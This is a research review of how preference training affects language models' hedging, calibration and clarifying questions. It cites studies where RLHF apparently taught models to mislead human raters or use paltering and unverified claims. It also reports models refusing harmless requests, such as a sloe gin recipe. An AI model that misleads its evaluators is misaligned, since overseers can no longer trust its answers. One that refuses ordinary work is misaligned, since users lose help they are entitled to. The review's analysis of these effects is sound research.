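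These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attribute a significant portion of the findings to major bugs. The training setup had cut the story passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A model can still learn to persuade from such examples, but not to answer correctly. The reviewers reran only the Chatbot Arena setup, using a newer Llama model and fixing the bugs, and RLHF appeared to greatly improve correctness instead of teaching the model to mislead. In the version posted on LessWrong, they add that they don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. The Chatbot Arena setup was the one closest to ordinary training on comparisons, so the numbers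 in the table are weak evidence about how large the effect is in practice.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on its Marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, unverified claims, paltering (misleading people with true statements) and weasel words (vague qualifiers). Training can therefore add hedge-like wording that doesn't tell the reader which claims to check, so counting hedges won't show whether a model flags its doubts in the right places.

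Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make may be harder to spot. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to get harder as the gap between an AI system's abilities and its overseer's widens. In the hedging example, harder supervision would mean moving down the first table.

### Benefits that come later or go to someone else

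A rater who compares a clarifying question with a finished Valentine's card has to guess how the user would answer and what card would follow. If the rater also scores how much better the finished card is, that rating depends on the same guess. Raters would have to guess less if they judged the conversation after it had continued.

A refusal that is better on average can lose every comparison if raters consider only the user's interests, even if they foresee every consequence. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request. Refusing makes 999 of them worse off by 1 unit each and stops the last one from doing 100,000 units of harm to others, for an average benefit of about 99 units per request. But if each user judges by their own interests, the refusal loses all 1,000 comparisons, because the malicious user wants the help too.

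Raters can count harm to others if someone asks them to. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgments to new cases, giving evidence about facts or community standards, and deciding with some authority as representatives of the public. The wording of the question can suggest a role. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the first, while asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all suggests the third. Both questions give raters more room to consider the victim's interests than asking which reply they would like to receive. Raters still have to estimate how many of the 1,000 users are malicious, which they can't do from two replies to one message.

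### What one hedge can't show

Hedging is useful to the extent that an assistant hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions, get 100 wrong, and hedge on 300. The first hedges on harder questions, which include 75 of its errors. Its hedged answers are wrong 25% of the time and its plain answers 3.6% of the time, so readers should check the hedged answers and can rely on the plain ones. The second hedges at random, so both kinds of answer are wrong about 10% of the time, and its hedges don't help readers decide which answers to check.

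On any one question, both assistants could give the same hedged reply. A rater who sees that reply next to a plain one can't tell which assistant wrote it, and asking how strongly the rater prefers one reply doesn't help. The first assistant's advantage also comes partly from its plain answers, which readers can trust more because it hedges elsewhere. A rater judging one pair lacks the history that lets repeat users learn what an assistant's hedges mean.

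### What changes when replies appear together

Psychologists have found that people can reverse their preferences when they see two options together instead of one at a time. Hsee (1996) asked students what they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the new-looking one, but those who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people can tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare it with.

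*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls this explanation the evaluability hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, features that are hard to judge alone count for more in a side-by-side comparison. The paper describes a test with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. When students judged the players side by side, they offered $228 for the first and $204 for the second. When students judged them separately, they offered $212 for the first and $256 for the second. Other students also learned that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% on most players, which made the figure easier to judge alone. They offered more for the first player than the second, both side by side and separately.

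Showing replies side by side could help or hurt cautious ones. A reader who sees one answer may hardly notice an "I think", but it is the only difference when the other answer is otherwise identical. But a missing warning is hard to notice until another reply includes it. If two replies give different answers to a factual question, the rater also learns that at least one is wrong.

Users normally see only one reply, so raters who compare two may also misjudge how much the difference will matter to users. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine having sold 0, 80, 160 or 240 copies of their own poetry book. Students who saw all four numbers predicted an average happiness of 3.3 out of 9 for 80 copies, 6.3 for 160 and 8.5 for 240. Among students who saw only one number, the averages were much closer, at 7.1, 7.6 and 7.9. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes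 due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. They reproduced the poetry-book result but found no consistent effect in the other experiment, where participants copied and pasted positive or negative words.

If the bias does apply to chat replies, it affects the amounts raters report as well as their votes. In the hedging example, suppose raters know the truth and value the 20-unit saving correctly. They would still report a negative average if they put the harm of a needless hedge at 2.3 units instead of 1.

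### Scoring one reply at a time

Several studies use language models as judges to compare side-by-side judgments with separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing reply in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. Across four open-weight models, the judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the replies directly, and in 9% when it scored each reply separately from 1 to 7. In a second dataset, where the paired replies were matched for how well they followed instructions, the models gave both replies the same score in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. The lower flip rate may partly reflect the coarse scores, since a judge that rarely separates two replies has fewer preferences to reverse.

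Separate scoring isn't always more accurate. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured how often AI judges agreed with people, first on replies designed to look good while failing to follow the instructions, then on ordinary replies.

| Test and judge | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading replies, GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| Misleading replies, GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% |
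| Ordinary replies, GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Jeong and colleagues read 100 of the explanations that judges gave for mistaken comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse reply but picked it anyway. Having the judge analyze each reply separately before comparing them raised accuracy on the misleading replies to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 and 86.2% for GPT-4o.

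Later results are also mixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that two small OpenAI models picked winners between replies whose separate scores differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models often changed their verdicts when the comparison was repeated. But in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared replies directly and detected real differences in quality that separate scoring had missed because it gave many replies the same score.

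These experiments mostly test surface features or general quality. The assertive rewrites come closest to removing a hedge, because their instructions asked for a tone that leaves no room for doubt. The results show that judges can reward confidence for its own sake, but the researchers didn't vary whether the confidence was justified. They also didn't test clarifying questions or refusals.

### Votes without a settled preference

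Some votes may not express a preference. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. They sort annotations into genuine preferences, preferences people construct on the spot, artifacts of how the question was asked, and responses with no preference behind them. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from harm ratings, the majority label changed for 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't average it out. The change alone doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, because the people removed may also hold different views from those who remained.

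Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They are concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden questions, which would include many refusals. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that weak preferences are also less stable. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They favored the same reply in 73.9% of the cases they had first rated "much better", but in only 58.6% of those rated "slightly better".

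Most votes against a useful hedge would reflect only a slight preference. If each vote were an independent, noisy reading of a fixed preference, and ties never occurred, those retest rates would mean that raters vote for the answer they prefer about 71% of the time when the preference is slight and about 85% of the time when it is strong. If one answer in ten were wrong and raters knew which ones, the hedge would then win about 35% of comparisons, close to the 34% in the earlier example with noisy raters.

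## Do raters and reward models penalize expressions of uncertainty?

In the examples so far, where one answer in ten is wrong, a useful hedge wins at most about 35% of its comparisons. Real preference data show a much smaller disadvantage. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched the four public datasets used to train an open reward model from OpenAssistant and found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so a hedged text won about 47% of the time.

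People still often blame preference training for making assistants overconfident. This explanation combines three claims: raters dislike hedges, reward models amplify that dislike, and trained models hedge less as a result. Each claim has different evidence, and one could be true without the others.

### How people rate hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues found that raters comparing pairs of texts preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and 8% less often than texts with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". But raters also preferred the emphatic texts 9% less often than plain ones. The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty.

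A simpler explanation is that the hedged texts were worse. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected these texts for their content. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so its labels may not be human votes.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer sounded. Quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious instruction produced the lowest-rated answers.

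The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves and found that crowdworkers had missed more factual errors in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than the models' ordinary answers, but the researchers counted fewer in the cautious ones.

Some of the low ratings were probably deserved, because the instruction changed the content along with the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead.

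Raters who can check an answer may not penalize hedging. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged whether answers to factual questions were correct, with the right answer in front of them. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. But someone who marks a hedged answer as correct might still prefer the plain version.

People probably rate an answer lower for sounding unsure when they can't check the facts. The size of the penalty is unknown, because none of these studies asked people to choose between two answers that differed only in whether they hedged.

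### How reward models score the same wording

Zhou and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant reward model. The prompts asked for the capital of a country, and the replies were only openings that stopped before the city, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones –1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged openings means that the hedged one would win about one comparison in 360. The 47% win rate in the training data corresponds to a gap of only about 0.1 points. The reward model appears to greatly exaggerate the preference in its training data, but these scores may not mean much, because replies that stop before the answer are very unusual text.

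In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test with complete answers. They took questions from four datasets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some of the answers, and measured how often each of five reward models scored the right answer above a wrong one. When only the right answer had the hedge, this accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The five models included the OpenAssistant one, which they call DeBERTa, and Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

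The table shows the drop for each model and how often a hedged right answer beat an unhedged wrong one on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The "after" columns show the results of a correction described below.

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy, before (points) | Drop in accuracy, after (points) | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one on MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
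| DeBERTa | 9.4 | –3.6 | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | –1.5 | 30.9% | 78.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 55.6% | 79.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 56.8% | 81.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 46.3% | 73.0% |

DeBERTa's accuracy drops the least, but it was low to begin with. In the paper's separate mathematics test, DeBERTa picked the right answer about half the time, which is no better than chance.

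Hedges also lowered the scores of wrong answers, where they would help the reader most. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, a hedged wrong answer beat an unhedged one less than 40% of the time. For Skywork-Llama-8B on grade-school mathematics, the hedged answer won 0.7% of the time. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a dataset of plausible wrong answers, where the hedged answer won 62.6% of the time.

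Even a tiny penalty could produce a win rate of 0.7%. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so if two answers are otherwise identical, the hedged one will lose every time. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of the penalty's size, because it happens only when the penalty is larger than the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar bias when replies stated their confidence as a number. They made two copies of a reply, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models they tested consistently favored the more confident copy, even when the reply was the one labeled as worse in the original dataset.

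There is therefore good evidence that reward models penalize hedges, but less evidence that they penalize them more than raters do. To show that, researchers would have to give people the same pairs of answers. Raters who can't tell which answer is right might choose the unhedged wrong one just as often as the reward models do.

### Removing the penalty

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, written $h$, and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists for answers with a hedge, did the same for the same answers without one, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of each reply's list that lies along this direction,

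$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

and computed the score from the result. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the correction didn't noticeably harm the models' other judgments.

The corrected models still respond to hedges, but differently on easy and hard questions. When a model had ranked the plain answers to a question correctly, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one in 55.5% to 76.5% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. When it had ranked them incorrectly, it usually scored the hedged version higher. If an assistant makes mistakes on the same questions as its reward model, these scores could teach it to hedge in roughly the right places. They could also encourage some needless hedges, since the hedged version still scores higher in a quarter to almost half of the cases where the model ranked the plain answers correctly.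 Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the corrected scores, so neither effect has been tested yet.

They also tried a version of the correction for confidence labels. Each answer came with the label "low", "medium" or "high", and they measured how well the highest-scoring label predicted whether the reward model had picked the right answer. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's choice of label was already fairly informative, and the correction removed some of that information along with the bias.

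Even a perfect correction would not make a reward model value the hedge properly. Fein and colleagues want the scores to follow the same order as OpenAI's ranking, but that order isn't enough to decide whether to hedge. The correction removes an extra penalty for hedging but adds no information about how much harm a hedge prevents.

### AI judges

Language models used as judges also penalize hedges, even when their only task is to decide which answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five judges from 2023 and 2024 on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. When only the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% for GPT-4o and from 77.0% to 46.8% for the smallest judge, Llama 3 8B. Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges.

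Judges sometimes penalized hedging even when they were given the right answer. In one set, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers when they were stated plainly but 73.7% when they were hedged. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

The paper also compares the outputs of two GPT models, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The stronger model won 58.6% of comparisons when neither model hedged, but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its replies. The hedges lowered its score on the Bradley-Terry scale by about 1.6 points, more than ten times the gap in the preference data that Zhou and colleagues analyzed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judge evaluated the same replies with hedges added, while the preference data contained different texts. But developers increasingly use AI judges to label preference pairs, so a penalty of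 this size could enter the training data even if no human rater would apply it.

More recent judges may have a similar bias. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared human votes with those of three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. All three models tended to favor replies that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace uncertainty. People did not share this preference and may have leaned slightly the other way. The comparison combines several traits, so it is only indirect evidence about how judges treat hedging.

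### Do trained models hedge less?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 MMLU questions. Without special instructions, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When the prompts asked for such expressions, most models used more emphatic phrases than hedges, and 47% of the emphatic answers were wrong.

To find out where this came from, the researchers compared models at different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version fine-tuned on instructions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The Llama 2 chat models also leaned more toward emphatic phrases than their base models did. However, these models differ in more than their preference training, and all are now old.

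Leng and colleagues compared one model before and after PPO, and another before and after DPO, by having each state its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. Stated confidence varied widely before preference training and was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards. In their own training runs, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. Changing the reward model so that it no longer favored high confidence on bad replies improved calibration, which is good evidence that this bias in reward models is one cause of overconfidence.

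Newer models show the same decline in calibration after they leave the base stage. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

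$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is one of $M$ groups and $N$ is the total number of predictions. The average error was 6.2 points for the base models and 19.3 points for the instruction-tuned versions, although accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised the error further, to 22.0 points. The effect varied a lot, from an increase of about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 36 for the smaller Gemma model, including the chat format.

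This comparison covers everything developers do after the base stage, so it can't show how much of the change comes from preference data. It also measures the probabilities a model assigns to answers, which may not match how confident its wording sounds to a reader. But when asked to state their confidence in numbers and in words, the instruction-tuned versions were again less well calibrated.

Models can also become overconfident when trained without raters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the same data. The preferred answers in its DPO pairs were the correct labels, and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or empty replies, so no rater had penalized hedging. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning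 for confidence calibration* (2026) also finds overconfidence in small models after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Training a model for high benchmark scores would therefore discourage it from expressing uncertainty even if human raters didn't object.

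On the other hand, a slight dislike among raters could have a large effect after strong optimization, even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate it. Suppose a reward model learns exactly the gap that corresponds to a 47% win rate for hedged replies, and the starting model hedges in half of its replies. By the formula from earlier, perfect optimization would reduce the share of hedged replies to 24% at $\beta = 0.1$, and to 9% at $\beta = 0.05$, the value that *Know When You're Wrong* used for DPO. Raters' dislike of hedges could therefore be an important cause of overconfidence, but existing studies don't separate it from the other causes.

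### What hedges are worth to readers

Zhou and colleagues measured the value of hedges in a game about obscure capital cities. In each round, participants saw a question and an answer from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. They could rely on the answer or look it up later. Relying on it earned 1 point if it was right and lost 1 point if it was wrong, while looking it up earned 0 points. Half of the answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin gave a total of 0, the same as always looking up the answer.

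In one version, Marvin sounded sure when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. Over 50 rounds, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. The researchers had picked capitals that few people know, so participants could hardly have relied on their own knowledge.

Leaving out the hedge would have misled readers. In a separate test without feedback, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Readers apparently take an unhedged answer as confident, which makes the plain wrong answers in the earlier examples more dangerous than they look.

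The researchers then tested what happens when Marvin is sometimes overconfident or underconfident. Each group of 25 people got five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds, then 30 rounds with accurate signals.

| Marvin's early behavior | Accuracy in the miscalibrated rounds | Accuracy in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sounded sure of five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedged on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

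Early overconfidence did lasting harm. Participants who had seen it also began to trust some hedged answers, even though every hedged answer in their version was wrong. Too much hedging did more harm at first, but participants recovered from it completely. If the two columns cover the first 20 and last 30 rounds, the totals are close, about 82% for the overconfident version and 85% for the underconfident one. The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to filter out spam, so the difference in recovery is more convincing than the difference in totals.

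The game shows that accurate hedges are useful, but it doesn't show that votes undervalue them. A needless hedge loses the player 1 point and a useful one saves 1 point, so hedging breaks even when 50% of answers are wrong, which is also the threshold under majority choice. In the accurate version, Marvin hedged only on wrong answers, whereas a real assistant has to hedge on many answers that turn out to be correct. An experiment to test whether votes undervalue hedges would need rarer mistakes with larger penalties, such as a loss of 20 points for relying on a wrong answer.

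### The cost of hedging too much

The underconfident version of the game shows that people ignore good answers when an assistant hedges too much. The assistant may also stop answering. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious and uncertain, crowdworkers marked 24% of replies as refusals, up from 3.5%. The requests were for things like summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so most of these refusals probably helped no one. In the same study, refusals lowered quality ratings more than any other kind of error.

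Preference training doesn't always make models sound more confident. In the study, Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF model, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. But when it was asked about sloe gin, a flavored gin, without any instruction about tone, it didn't give a recipe. It warned that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients, and it suggested buying a safe alternative. Llama 2's separate reward model for safety may explain this caution.

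## Does preference training reduce clarifying questions?

The evidence that preference training makes models ask fewer clarifying questions is mixed. There is somewhat better evidence that it makes them worse at choosing when to ask. Clarifying questions might be expected to do even worse than hedged replies in side-by-side comparisons, because they usually replace the answer instead of qualifying it. A rater who sees one reply from each model then has to choose between a finished answer and the prospect of a better one.

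### Models in the place of human experts

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three things people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other, which linguists call grounding acts. These are asking clarifying questions about what the other person meant, asking follow-up questions to learn more, and acknowledging what they have heard ("I see").

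The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which a helper supports someone in distress, a teacher tutors an English learner, or one person persuades another to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns (the helper's, teacher's or persuader's), they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in both the experts' messages and GPT-3.5's. On average over the three acts, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain one.

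Even the humans rarely asked clarifying questions. Supporters asked them in 3.05% of their messages, teachers in 3.77% and persuaders in 0.28%. GPT-3.5 asked them in 0.57% of its messages as a teacher and never as a supporter or persuader. Any of GPT-3.5's several training stages could have caused this large gap.

### Asking less, or asking at the wrong moment

Shaikh and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, themselves to separate the stages. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs in which an AI chose the better reply. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and had each one replay the emotional-support conversations.

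They measured how often each version asked and how well its timing matched the human supporters'. For timing they used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of turns on which the model and the human made the same choice and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The correction for chance matters because clarifying questions are so rare. Two speakers who each asked at random in 3% of their turns would agree on 94% of turns, but their kappa would be zero.

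Agreement showed no trend during the first stage and declined during DPO. For clarifying questions, the correlation between the number of DPO steps and agreement (kappa) was –0.78. This correlation measures how steadily agreement fell but not by how much, and all ten data points come from one training run.

In versions of Llama 7B that another group had trained on human feedback, the rate of grounding acts was 7.0% lower after PPO and 12.1% lower after DPO than after fine-tuning alone. These figures average all three grounding acts, and clarifying questions followed a different pattern.

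| Who wrote the supporter's messages | Messages with a clarifying question | Kappa for clarifying questions | Messages with a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.05% | 48 | 27.9% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.47% | 12 | 20.0% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned, then DPO | 0.93% | 10 | 16.0% |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 3.01% | 14 | 15.6% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 2.24% | 14 | 15.2% |
| Llama, fine-tuned, then DPO | 2.11% | 5 | 11.2% |
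| Llama, fine-tuned, then PPO | 2.58% | 7 | 12.1% |

The human kappa comes from a separate test in which pairs of counselors independently continued the same conversations. It is based on only four clarifying questions.

Preference training raised the rate of clarifying questions in two of the three cases and lowered it slightly in the third. Llama's largest drop in clarifying questions came earlier, during training on example conversations. Follow-up questions fell by 20–26% in all three cases. Agreement on when to clarify also fell in all three, by more than half for Llama but slightly for Mistral.

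The clarification results are based on few questions. The 100 support conversations contain roughly 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral went from about 5 clarifying questions to about 10. The drop in follow-up questions is therefore more reliable than any of these results.

Judging from the preference data, the effect should have been larger. Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.77% of the preferred replies in UltraFeedback and 18.35% of the rejected ones. Replies with questions were therefore preferred about 43% of the time, compared with 47% for the hedged texts in Zhou and colleagues' data. A 43% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. By the earlier formula, perfect optimization at $\beta = 0.1$ would cut the odds of asking by 94%, but Mistral's follow-up questions fell by only a fifth. Either the training was far from perfect or the pattern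 in UltraFeedback didn't carry over to emotional support.

The count also includes every kind of question, even an offer of further help at the end of a complete answer. An AI chose the winners, so the count can't show that people dislike questions.

### Why one turn is too short

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville et al., 2024) explains why raters might undervalue questions. A user has a goal $\theta$ and types a request $q$ that reveals only part of it. The user cares about $\mathcal{U}(\theta, C)$, the value of the whole conversation $C$, but RLHF usually maximizes $\mathcal{U}(\theta, q, a)$, the value of a single reply $a$ as judged by a rater who has to guess $\theta$. This leaves out whatever a question adds later in the conversation, and an attempt at an answer may look more helpful even if it is wrong.

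To check how often the problem arises, they then had a language model classify 600 opening messages from the OpenAssistant dataset. It labeled more than 23% as missing critical information. One user, for example, asked for parking near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend had stopped talking to them. GPT-4 usually answered such messages directly.

In a simulation, GPT-4 recommended movies to users played by another language model. Each user had up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them in the request, and revealed the others only when asked about them. GPT-4 either responded as usual, asked about up to three important factors, or listed options for each thing it didn't know. A recommendation's score was the fraction of requirements that the suggested movies met.

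Asking a clarifying question scored zero after the first reply, because GPT-4 hadn't recommended anything yet. After the second reply, it scored much higher than answering immediately, especially when the request was vague. A rater who read only the first reply would have ranked asking last, even though it was the best strategy.

The simulation shows that single-turn judgments can produce the wrong ranking, but it doesn't show that they are why GPT-4 rarely asks clarifying questions. The researchers call that explanation a conjecture, and they changed GPT-4's prompts rather than its training. Their simulated users also answered every question willingly, which real users may not do.

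Some useful clarifying questions would lose most side-by-side comparisons even if raters saw how the conversation continued. Suppose an assistant's first guess would suit the user 70% of the time, a question inconveniences the user by 1 unit, and a wrong guess does so by 10. Asking is then 1 unit worse in 70% of cases and 9 units better in the other 30%, which makes it 2 units better on average. But a rater who read both conversations to the end and always picked the better one would choose the question only 30% of the time.

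### What happens when the assistant doesn't ask

In real chats, users do more than assistants to clear up misunderstandings. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) used a language model to label logs from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6% of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. In 45% of their turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which is another way to deal with an unclear request.

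The researchers also labeled conversations from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. These assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the low rate in the chat logs isn't clear evidence of a deficit, although the datasets cover different tasks. The datasets differed much more in other behaviors. The human assistants gave too much in 5% of their turns, and their users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did.

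Users of the AI assistants corrected or rephrased their requests in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns were attempts to fix a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the chance that the user's next turn would be another was 30%. In Bing Chat, the corresponding figures were 8% and 32%. An early clarifying question might have prevented some of these repeated corrections, but hard requests could also produce them whatever the assistant does.

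Shaikh and colleagues turned the logs into a benchmark of about 1,700 opening messages. They trained a model to predict from the opening message alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up, and kept the messages it classified confidently and correctly. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a suitable question in an average of 2.22% of the cases that called for one, and correctly asked no question in 96.09% of the others. The benchmark counts a message as calling for a question if the user later needed more turns, but that doesn't establish that a question would have helped.

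### How often current models ask

Failing to notice ambiguity only partly explains why models rarely ask clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, factual questions with several possible meanings, such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses took in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models said yes in 60–80% of cases. When given only the question, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test this.

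Newer models also tend to answer without first asking for clarification. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous requests, with a simulated user who corrected wrong assumptions. On factual questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88. Only about 30% of their conversations had neither wrong assumptions nor needless questions.

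Agents that carry out longer tasks ask more often, but still in a minority of cases. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred part of the instructions for 48 computer tasks and ran five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages what it sees. Agents asked for information or permission in 8.5–10.7% of these runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. How often an agent asks therefore depends heavily on its harness as well as on the model's training.

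The agents asked mostly when they were stuck. They succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but in only 12.5% when the goal was missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the agents' questions would have raised the latter figure to 36.6%. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain files, the agents usually finished the task but broke the rule, so no run counted as a success. Answering their questions would have raised success by only 3.2 points, which implies that they asked in roughly 4% of these runs. They had little reason to ask about a rule when nothing suggested that it existed.

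Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

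The tendency to answer first has persisted into 2026, though developers can evidently reduce it. It is still unclear how much of it comes from preference training, because none of these newer studies compares a model before and after that training.

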